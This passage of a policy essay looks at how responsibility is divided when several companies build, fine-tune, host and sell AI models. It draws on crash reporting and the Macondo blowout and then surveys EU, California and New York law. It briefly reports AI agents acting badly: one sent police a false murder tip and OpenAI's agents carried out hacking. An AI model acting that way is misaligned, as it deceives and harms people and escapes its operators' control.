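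This approach produces duplicates, because the car maker, the software developer and the operator may each report the same crash, and a company may file again when it learns more. NHTSA warns against treating the number of reports as the number of crashes, and it publishes an identifier that links reports of the same incident. It did not require companies to report mileage, so even a correct count of crashes would not give a crash rate per mile.

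NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment was partly meant to remove duplicate requirements. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and no longer required them to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a company often knows little on the first day. Leaving out minor crashes is riskier, because several of them together may reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

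Requiring reports from every company involved seems worthwhile, even if it produces duplicates. NHTSA can merge two reports of the same crash, but it would receive none if each company left the reporting to the other. If two reports disagree, the regulator also knows what to investigate. The same reasoning would apply to duties to report AI incidents, since each company may know only part of what went wrong.

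Matching the reports would be much harder than it is for car crashes, which have a time and a place, and often a police record. A seller might receive a parent's complaint about several months of conversations while the lab noticed only an unusual pattern of answers in its own tests, and neither would know that the two were connected. Apple and Google deliberately keep no record of Siri requests on their servers. A regulator could ask companies to give each conversation an identifier, stored only on the user's device, that the user could include in a complaint to both companies.

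## The Macondo oil well: one operator, two co-owners and several contractors

Offshore oil wells often have several owners, because a single well can cost more than $100 million and yield nothing worth selling. The owners usually sign a joint operating agreement that makes one of them the operator. The operator plans and runs the work, while the others, called non-operators, pay their share of the costs and take their share of the oil.

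Non-operators mostly have a say over spending. The contents list in Law Insider's *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement Macondo Prospect* includes an annual operating plan and an "authorization for expenditure", the form on which an operator typically asks its partners to approve the cost of a job. A partner that dislikes a proposal can often stay out of it. Justia's *Offshore Operating Agreement between BP Exploration & Production Inc. and EEX Corporation* (2002), an earlier BP contract based on an industry model form, calls work by only some of the owners a "non-consent operation". Owners who stay out usually give up income from the work until the others have recovered their costs, often several times over. These rights help a partner avoid paying for work it considers unwise, but do little to help it stop a dangerous job already under way.

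BP owned 65 percent of the Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, and was its operator. Anadarko Petroleum owned 25 percent and MOEX, part of the Japanese group Mitsui, owned 10 percent (*United States v. BP*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana). BP hired contractors for most of the physical work. Transocean owned the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and employed its crew. Halliburton pumped the cement and helped monitor the well.

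On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst up the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days.

### The pressure test

BP had finished drilling and wanted to seal the well so that the rig could leave. Heavy drilling mud had been holding down the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold back the oil and gas instead.

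A negative pressure test checks whether a well is sealed. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, releases any pressure in the well and watches. If pressure builds up again or fluid flows out, something is leaking into the well. Every expert at the later trial agreed that people in the drilling industry easily understand the criteria for passing.

The court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) describe how the test went wrong. BP's two well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, supervised the test, and Transocean's crew carried it out. The crew began at 4:55 p.m. by measuring pressure on the drill pipe, as it usually did. When the readings looked wrong, the BP leaders moved the test to the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the valves on the seabed. No fluid came out of the kill line for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still showed a pressure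 of 1,400 pounds per square inch.

At 7:55 p.m. the BP leaders declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew agreed. They attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", which no witness at the trial had heard of as a reason to pass such a test. A blockage in the kill line had caused a false reading. The court blamed the blockage on BP's decision to save money by using leftover material to separate the mud from the seawater.

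Transocean's crew had the authority to stop work, and BP could not have forced it to continue. This authority did not help because the crew and the BP leaders had reached the same wrong conclusion.

Claims Journal (2011) reports that a presidential commission on the spill regretted that nobody on the rig had consulted a knowledgeable BP engineer who was visiting that day. It thought that consulting him, or any engineer on shore, might have prevented the blowout. The court's findings make this less certain. At 8:52 p.m. Donald Vidrine, one of the BP leaders, telephoned Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, and mentioned the pressure. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and Hafle did not press him. The call ended 36 minutes before gas passed the seabed valves, long enough to close the well.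 Hafle might have been firmer if Vidrine had called before the test was passed, but Vidrine, the man in charge, did hear a BP expert's objection and went ahead anyway.

BP's accident report stated that its investigators had found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure. The investigators knew of the call, and the court inferred that they had left it out to avoid further blame.

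### Two safety systems and a five-page bridge

Neither BP nor Transocean had given the crew an adequate written procedure for the test. The court held that BP was responsible for designing one. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, found that BP had supplied written steps for replacing the mud but no instructions for the test. The plan BP sent to the rig on 16 April omitted the test. Transocean's manager on the rig insisted on doing one, which he described as his own policy.

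Transocean's well control handbook did not cover these tests either. The Board found only one Transocean worksheet for them, and it was too general for this well. Each company had presumed that the other was taking care of the procedure. BP said afterwards that it had expected the crew to follow their regular practice, while Transocean said that BP should have written the procedure.

BP had also left Transocean out of the discussions that produced the plan for sealing the well. Hafle thought the cement job was on the "ragged edge", but according to the Board, nobody had told the crew that the cement was more likely than usual to fail. The crew might have been more suspicious of the pressure reading if they had known.

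BP and Transocean each had a safety management system, a set of company rules for finding and controlling hazards. They agreed to use Transocean's system on the rig and to cover any gaps between the two in a five-page "bridging document". Its main table listed six topics, such as fall protection, protective equipment and travel, and the Board considered five of them to be about personal safety. The document contained nothing specific about preventing a blowout. In it, the companies promised to form a joint steering team to resolve gaps, but they set no date.

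BP had earlier chances to make the division of safety responsibilities clearer. In 2008 its drilling managers saw a proposal to list which safety tasks belonged to BP and which to the contractor, but BP did not implement it. In February 2010 a BP team found that most of the bridging documents on contractors' rigs were out of date or poorly understood.

The court nonetheless concluded that the evidence had not shown BP's safety system, including its use of bridging documents, to be defective or a cause of the accident. The court was deciding who was legally at fault, while the Board wanted to prevent the next accident, so it is not surprising they gave the bridging document different weight. A longer document might not have prevented the blowout, because the people on the rig saw the pressure, discussed it in detail and explained it away. But the pressure would have been harder to explain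 away if both companies had signed a rule that pressure on either pipe meant the test had failed.

### How the court divided the blame

In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent.

Barbier weighed the companies' mistakes rather than counting them. BP had the final say on the test and had moved it to the kill line. It had also heard Hafle's warning, which Vidrine is not known to have passed on to the crew. BP made its bad decisions over a long period, while Transocean's crew made most of its mistakes within a short time, during an emergency that BP had largely created. Halliburton's 3 percent was for failing to notice warning signs while monitoring the well. Its cement was unstable, but Barbier concluded that the well had leaked because the cement was in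 the wrong place.

The percentages did not determine what each company finally paid. BP had promised in its contracts to cover some of the contractors' losses, and Barbier held it to those promises. Where liability is joint and several, an injured person may also claim the whole loss from one company, whatever its share of the fault. Courthouse News reported that Transocean still had to pay $1 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution.

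### The fine for a partner that did nothing

Anadarko had no part in the decisions that caused the blowout, but in 2011 it agreed to pay BP $4 billion towards damage claims and the clean-up, according to Carrier Management (2015). The next year Barbier ruled that the Clean Water Act made the well's co-owners automatically liable for penalties as well. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015), the government had almost never pursued non-operating owners over a spill before.

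In November 2015 Barbier fined Anadarko $159.5 million. He observed that this came to $50 per barrel spilled and only 4.5 percent of the maximum, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Passive Owner Fined Nearly $160MM for DWH Spill* (2015). MOEX had already settled for $70 million in penalties.

Anadarko objected to "penalizing a non-operator for events beyond its control" (Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*). Barbier accepted part of this argument. He worried that a high fine might discourage investment in oil wells, but thought it might also make investors choose their operators more carefully (Montgomery McCracken's *Deepwater Horizon*). Because Anadarko was not at fault, there was little reason to punish it, but Barbier still wanted the business that had caused the pollution, rather than the public, to bear the cost.

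The fine gives a passive owner a reason to investigate an operator before signing. Once drilling starts, it gives the owner a reason to worry but no extra power to act. Even if Anadarko had been far more worried about Macondo, it would still have had nobody present when the BP leaders judged the test a success.

### Authority to stop, and one person in charge

In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement required offshore drilling companies to adopt two kinds of authority. Under stop work authority, everyone on an installation may halt a job or refuse a task that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The rule protects them from reprisals (CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, which reproduces the regulation). Operators must also define who has ultimate work authority, which is the final say on safety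 and operations at each installation at any given time (Occupational Health & Safety's *SEMS II Rule Mandates Stop Work Authority* (2013)). After a stoppage, that person decides when the danger has passed and work can resume.

Ultimate work authority addresses a failure later on the night of the blowout. The rig had an emergency system that could seal the well and disconnect the rig from it. Transocean's policies generally put the installation manager in charge during drilling and the ship's captain in charge during an emergency, but a company letter from 2009 said that controlling a well did not count as an emergency. The captain did not think he had the authority to disconnect, and he wanted the manager's permission even after the explosions, with the rig on fire. The court found that disconnecting promptly would have sealed the well. It would not have prevented the explosions, but it would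 probably have made the fire less severe.

The rules would have helped less with the pressure test, because a clear chain of command speeds up decisions but doesn't ensure they are right. The crew could already stop work, and the BP leaders already had the final say on whether the test had passed.

There is little evidence that the rules have made drilling safer. In a 2016 draft report, the Chemical Safety Board found that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf of Mexico (ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* (2016)). The Board's chair, Vanessa Allen Sutherland, said that regulators still needed better tools for monitoring safety and that workers needed a meaningful part in it (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB*). Both judgements were about the whole regulatory system, so the two kinds of authority may have helped even though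 the system remained weak.

Their effect would be hard to measure, because blowouts on this scale are so rare that several years without one would prove very little. The number of times workers stop a job is not a much better measure, since it could rise because they feel safer speaking up or because the work has become more dangerous.

Bridging documents remained a problem after the accident, at least in Europe. Regulators inspected eleven North Sea rigs in 2012 and 2013 and found that the documents often left roles unclear and that the people affected by them had not checked them properly. In November 2013, an American industry body published guidance on aligning companies' safety systems, but following it was voluntary.

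### Could a jointly held AI model have an operator?

Some co-developed products already have something close to an operator. Apple decides when to release Siri and can withdraw it, although Google helped make the models and hosts the largest one. Naming Apple as operator would mainly confirm this publicly. Naming an operator would be more useful for a product such as the one Mattel and OpenAI planned, where the companies have not disclosed who must approve a launch or deal with a harmful reply.

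A single operator is harder to imagine for a model that exists in several copies. Macondo was one well with one rig above it, so whoever ran the rig ran the well. Microsoft and OpenAI can each run OpenAI's models on separate servers, and neither can switch off the other's copy, so they would need to name an operator for each product or service.

For Bing's test in India, the operator would have been Microsoft, and naming it would have changed very little because everyone knew who ran Bing. The problem was that OpenAI had no practical way to stop a test that had skipped the joint safety board. A joint operating agreement would not have provided one, because a non-operator's votes mostly concern spending. On paper, the safety board gave OpenAI more influence over safety than Anadarko had at Macondo. AI companies that copied the oil industry's contract would therefore need to add a partner's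 right to see safety results and demand a halt.

AI labs could adopt stop work authority more easily, particularly before a release. With a protected right to stop work, the OpenAI employee who knew about the Indian test could have had it paused, instead of having to catch a director on her way out of a meeting. The right would have to extend to a partner's product, as it does offshore, where a contractor's staff can stop the operator's job. It would also have to cover more than imminent danger, because a chatbot may harm someone gradually over months of conversation.

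Halting a model already in use can itself be dangerous. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and a hospital could have a similar worry about software its doctors rely on. Leaving a well half-sealed is also unsafe, so drillers plan how to close it before they start drilling. Companies deploying a model could likewise agree beforehand on an older version or a manual process to fall back on.

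The bridging document may be the most useful part to copy, provided the companies write a better one. For a model that a partner has fine-tuned, it should specify who tests the final version, which results count as a failure and who may overrule the testers or the failure criteria. Defining failure will be difficult. Drillers had an agreed standard for a negative pressure test and still convinced themselves that a failed test had passed. AI companies often have no such standard, which makes it even easier for them to explain away a bad result.

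They should also consider who makes the final decision on safety. By April 2010 Macondo was 54 days behind schedule, and each extra day cost BP about $1 million. As operator, BP decided whether the well was safe while also paying most of the cost of delay. The company that sells an AI product is often the natural choice of operator, but it may be under the same pressure to launch. A safety reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date would be a better choice to have final authority over a failed test.

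## Which company the law holds responsible

Companies that build an AI model together often don't name an operator, whereas everyone involved in the Macondo well knew that BP was its operator. Which company is responsible therefore depends on how each law defines it, and the definitions differ. Some laws require a company to test its models, publish information or report accidents, and let a public authority fine it if it doesn't. Others let an injured person claim compensation. A company can be subject to one kind of law but not the other.

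### Who counts as a provider in Europe

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. Under the definition quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider develops an AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model or is based in Europe. A company that pays another to build a model and then markets it under its own name is therefore the provider.

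The Act also places duties on a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer that sorts job applications with one. The word is confusing because most people in the industry would say that the company releasing a model deploys it.

A model and the product built around it can have different providers. If a lab supplies a model to a partner in the EU that builds it into an app, the lab is the model's provider and the partner is normally the app's provider. The lab must then give the partner documentation, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies and how to integrate it.

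A lab that supplies the model to a partner outside Europe is still the model's provider if the partner later sells the product in Europe, unless the lab has clearly ruled out the European market. In that case, the partner becomes the provider.

When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the Commission usually considers the coordinator the provider, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself. The guidelines don't require the companies to appoint a coordinator, so two companies that run a project as equals could each reasonably expect the other to file the paperwork.

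Apple is probably the provider of the five models behind Siri AI wherever it offers them in Europe, because it helped develop them and put its name on them. Cloud Pro, the largest, is harder to classify. Apple is the provider if it commissioned Google to build the model. If Apple instead fine-tuned a finished version of Gemini, Google may still be the provider, depending on how much Apple changed.

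Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment firm that adapted a general chatbot to rank candidates would become a provider even if it did not change the model's weights. The original provider is then no longer the provider of the new version, but it must cooperate and give the new provider the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. If a partner only adds its name, the companies may divide the duties differently by contract.

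The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, so a company that rebrands a high-risk system may not have to meet them yet.

### The one-third test for fine-tuning

The Act doesn't define when a company that alters another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual computer calculations).

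As a practical test, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a base model that took 6×10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 2×10^25. A partner that used 1.5×10^25 operations for fine-tuning would stay below it, even though a model trained from scratch with that much computing would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

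If the partner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the lab used, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. In this example, that is a sixth of the ordinary threshold. A partner that used 10^25 operations would therefore become a provider if the lab kept the amount secret, but not if the lab disclosed it. Any company planning a large modification has a good reason to ask for this information before signing.

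Above the threshold, the partner has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the partner must also notify the Commission, evaluate the altered model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

If a modification falls below the threshold, the lab remains the only provider of the model. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a lab cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks. This implies that a lab should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is difficult when the partner has the weights and may never show the lab the modified model.

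Computing is easy to measure, so a company can work out its legal position before it starts training, which helps small firms with few lawyers. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative" and concedes that few modifications currently reach it. It could still decide that a small but dangerous change was significant, though the company responsible would have had little warning.

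It is also unclear who has modified a model when a customer chooses the training examples and the host trains it, as on Microsoft's Foundry. The Commission would consider who controls the weights, so Microsoft, as the host, might count as the modifier even if the customer wrote every example.

The Commission follows the guidelines when it enforces the Act, though they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, request that a provider recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

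About three weeks after gaining these powers, the Commission sent its first requests for information, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients. A recall would test the Commission's powers more than these requests did if a partner had its own copy of the weights.

### Compensation for defective products

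A fine does not compensate the person who was hurt. In Europe, that person's best way to seek damages will often be the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so the old rules still govern earlier products.

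A claimant under the directive must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that a company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances. These include the foreseeable effect of other products used with the product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

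Harm means death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or the loss of private data. A child upset by a conversation with a Kumma bear would probably have no claim unless the distress became a recognised illness. Someone who lost money by following a chatbot's investment advice would have no claim.

The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts it as one and, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A lab can therefore be the maker of a defective component in another company's product, much as LG was for the Chevrolet Bolt. A host may be a component maker too, because the directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to work.

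The company that puts its name on the finished product is liable as its manufacturer, even if another company engineered it. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that if another company substantially alters the product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market, liability moves to that company, unless the harm came from a part it hadn't altered. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. These defences give a lab and its partner reason to blame each other. With a fine-tuned model, they can easily dispute who caused a fault, because the original training and the later training are mixed together in the same weights.

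The directive makes the liable companies jointly and severally liable, so the injured person avoids most of this argument. If a court finds a lab, a fine-tuner and a seller all liable for a loss of €900,000, the claimant may collect the full amount from whichever company is easiest to reach. That company can then seek contributions from the other two, which lawyers call recourse. If the seller is bankrupt, the other companies cover its share, and the claimant still gets €900,000.

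Bankruptcy is a realistic danger. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Character.AI had filed for it by mid-October 2026. A European family with a claim against a company in bankruptcy would want a solvent supplier to sue as well.

Companies cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but they can agree among themselves who will ultimately pay. For example, a large company may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software firm that supplied a component. The directive specifically provides for such waivers, which should help start-ups sell to big manufacturers. It has no similar provision for a small toy maker that builds on a large lab's model, even though the toy maker would probably have less bargaining power than the lab.

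Proof remains difficult when the evidence is on another company's servers. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively hard to prove because of technical complexity. These powers should help against a host that keeps logs, but would help less against Apple, which keeps no server record of Siri conversations.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that a company was at fault. It would have covered harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination by a hiring system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.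 People with such claims now have to rely on national laws, which vary.

Some members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have since complained of gaps in the law, according to Jahangir. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. It may be enough to prevent harm, but it does not give anyone a right to compensation.

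### Frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the two states' laws are now very similar.

Both state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model trained with 6×10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold but falls under neither state law.

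A company that only hosts somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. A company that only fine-tunes one is unlikely to be, but the wording is unclear. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total computing power for a model includes the original training and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". However, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a company counts only the computing power it used itself.

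Suppose a lab trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and a partner fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 crosses the threshold, but neither company has used that much on its own. The model could therefore count as a frontier model even though neither company counts as a frontier developer.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the two companies should count their computing together. SB 53 contains no such definition.

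A frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when it deploys the model. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

Under these laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A lab that gives its weights to a partner would therefore normally have to publish the report before any consumer sees the model. The lab need not do so if it shares the weights mainly to develop or evaluate the model. It is unclear whether the partner could then evaluate the model on the public, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India.

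Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. In California they have 15 days from discovering one. In New York they have 72 hours from determining that an incident has happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. In both states they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of the public may report incidents too, so a host that found something alarming in its logs could report it, but neither law requires it to.

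Hochul evidently expected developers to report on models that others had altered. When she signed the original act, she wrote that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The rewritten law leaves this out. Her statement would still help a lab explain an incomplete report, but it would not help the lab get the missing facts from the company that has them.

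Few failures would count as critical safety incidents. The definition covers the theft or unauthorised alteration of weights, or a loss of control, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

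These conditions exclude nearly everything in the cases so far, including Kumma's conversations. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hacking by OpenAI's agents either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

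Only the large developers face fines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3 percent or more.

New York's law also does not let injured people sue under it, and it allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Both states leave other laws in place, so a family can still sue for negligence or a defective product, as Megan Garcia did in Florida.

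SB 53 protects employees of a frontier developer who assess catastrophic risks and warn the authorities or suitable colleagues of a serious danger. It does not protect a safety engineer at a partner company that only fine-tunes the model, though other whistleblower laws may.

New York also requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its owners every two years, or sooner if something important changes. A privately held developer must list anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, which would include a partner with a stake as large as Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI. The statement would not show what the partner is allowed to do with the models.

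Neither law would do much about military use. Both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California followed SB 53 with new laws in 2026, which set what the governor's office called the country's first standards for independent audits of AI. The definitions in SB 53 may also change, because a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

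### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge those laws in court. The White House followed with a plan for legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws conflict with federal ones. None of these is an act of Congress. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

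SB 53 therefore remained in force at the end of November 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January. Congress could change that. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act covers those subjects.

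The bill would still let states regulate companies that deploy or use AI, so the definition of a developer is important for partnerships. If a company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer, the bill might shield it from new state rules, but a state could still regulate it as a deployer. In November, Trahan proposed a version under which state laws would remain in force if they protected people better than the federal law. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult if a state's law covered more companies but imposed lighter duties on each.

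Senate negotiators have been working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier model safety, but thought its override of state laws was so broad that the bill, as written, would do more harm than good.

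### One injury and three companies

Suppose that in 2027 company A, a large lab, trains a model with 3×10^26 operations. Company B licenses the weights, fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations and hosts it. Company C sells it under C's own name as a household advice app in Europe, California and New York. A customer follows the app's advice to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting gas puts her in hospital.

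In Europe, A is the provider of the model and C is the provider of the app. B's computing is far below the one-third threshold, which is 10^26 for this model, and also below the lower threshold that would apply if A kept its own computing secret. In the two American states, only A is a frontier developer.

| Law | Who must report the injury | Who can face a fine | Whom the customer can sue under it |
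|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A, once it knows | A, for failing in its duties as model provider; C, for breaking the rules for its app | Nobody |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nobody | C as manufacturer; A and B if their parts were defective |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | A, but only for other breaches | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | A, but only for other breaches | Nobody |

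A has to report the injury in Europe because the Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly, as one in which a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to someone's health. But C received the complaint and B has the record of the conversation, so A may never hear of the injury unless their contracts require them to tell A. C would have its own duty to report if the app were high-risk, but a household advice app normally isn't.

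The customer's legal position depends on where she lives. A European can sue all three companies without proving carelessness, and collect the full damages from whichever can pay. A Californian or New Yorker has to sue under the state's ordinary law on negligence and defective products. Courts are still working out how that law applies to chatbots. A may also argue that B's fine-tuning removed the model's caution about chemicals.

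The state laws would apply to a much worse accident. If the model helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, A would have to report this to California within 15 days of discovering it and to New York within 72 hours. B might learn of it first from its logs, but these laws would not require B to tell either state. If A had trained the model with 6×10^25 operations instead, neither state would require anyone to report it.

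The customer's neighbours also need someone to stop the app from repeating the advice. The European Commission could ask A to recall the model, but B is running it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no power to order a model off the market. B could block the dangerous answer with a filter in an afternoon, but these laws assign B the fewest duties.

### Strict liability

Several politicians and commentators argued in 2026 that AI companies should face strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions they took. He links growing support for the idea to a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in which an agent at Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic did not tell the affected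 governments until months later.

The proposals vary in strictness. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse those models. The duty of care in the Senate's draft bill is milder, since a company could normally meet it by taking reasonable precautions. The EU's product directive is somewhere in between. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must still show a defect, which is not required under strict liability for a dangerous animal such as a tiger.

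In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a company that uses AI to deal with the public should be held responsible for it. A company answers for what its employees write or sign, and he argues that if it did not answer for AI in the same way, it would have a perverse incentive to replace employees with AI. He cites a German court that held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries, and a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented.

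Those cases are easier to resolve than most involving partnerships, because Google made both the model and the product, and Air Canada could repay one passenger without understanding how its chatbot worked. Schneier also mentions Visa's agreement with OpenAI to build agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. From the customer's point of view, it should, because Visa handles the payment and can reverse it. But if OpenAI's model caused the mistake, Visa could refund customers for years without being able to fix the problem. Visa would need a right of recourse against OpenAI, or at least a contract requiring OpenAI to investigate.

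Making the lab strictly liable instead would put the cost on the company that can retrain the model, but the lab would also pay for harm caused by a partner's bad instructions or missing filters, which it may never see. Joint and several liability is a reasonable compromise because the injured person gets paid, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves using evidence that she could not have obtained.

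One of Kahn's three objections to strict liability is that it might not work. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show that the model caused the harm, which is often harder. A lab also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses, and insurers would probably insist on inspecting the product first. But it would not cover the worst cases, for which the power to block a release is a better safeguard than a promise to pay afterwards.

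He also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A lab might stop publishing its weights if it had to pay for any harm strangers caused with them. Lawmakers could exempt the original developer once someone else substantially alters the model, much as the EU's directive does for products. But the people who strip a model of its safeguards may be anonymous or have no money, and their victims would then be unable to recover damages from anyone. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the benefits of open models justify leaving some of those victims uncompensated.

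Kahn's remaining objection is that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. A lab that is liable for a partner's app may prefer to build the app itself, so that it can choose the safeguards and keep the profit. This would make responsibility clearer, but it would leave fewer independent companies and give a few labs control over more of the economy. A less drastic option would be for labs to charge riskier partners more.

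## Who held which control in each case, and what that did to the incentive for care

For the cars and the oil well in this table, "release approval" means the decision to go ahead and "withdrawal" means the power to stop. "Not public" marks terms the companies have not disclosed.

| Case | Release approval | Modification | Hosting and monitoring | Withdrawal | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
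| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | Joint safety board on paper, Microsoft in practice | OpenAI for the model, Microsoft for the product | Microsoft | Microsoft | No known penalty for Microsoft |
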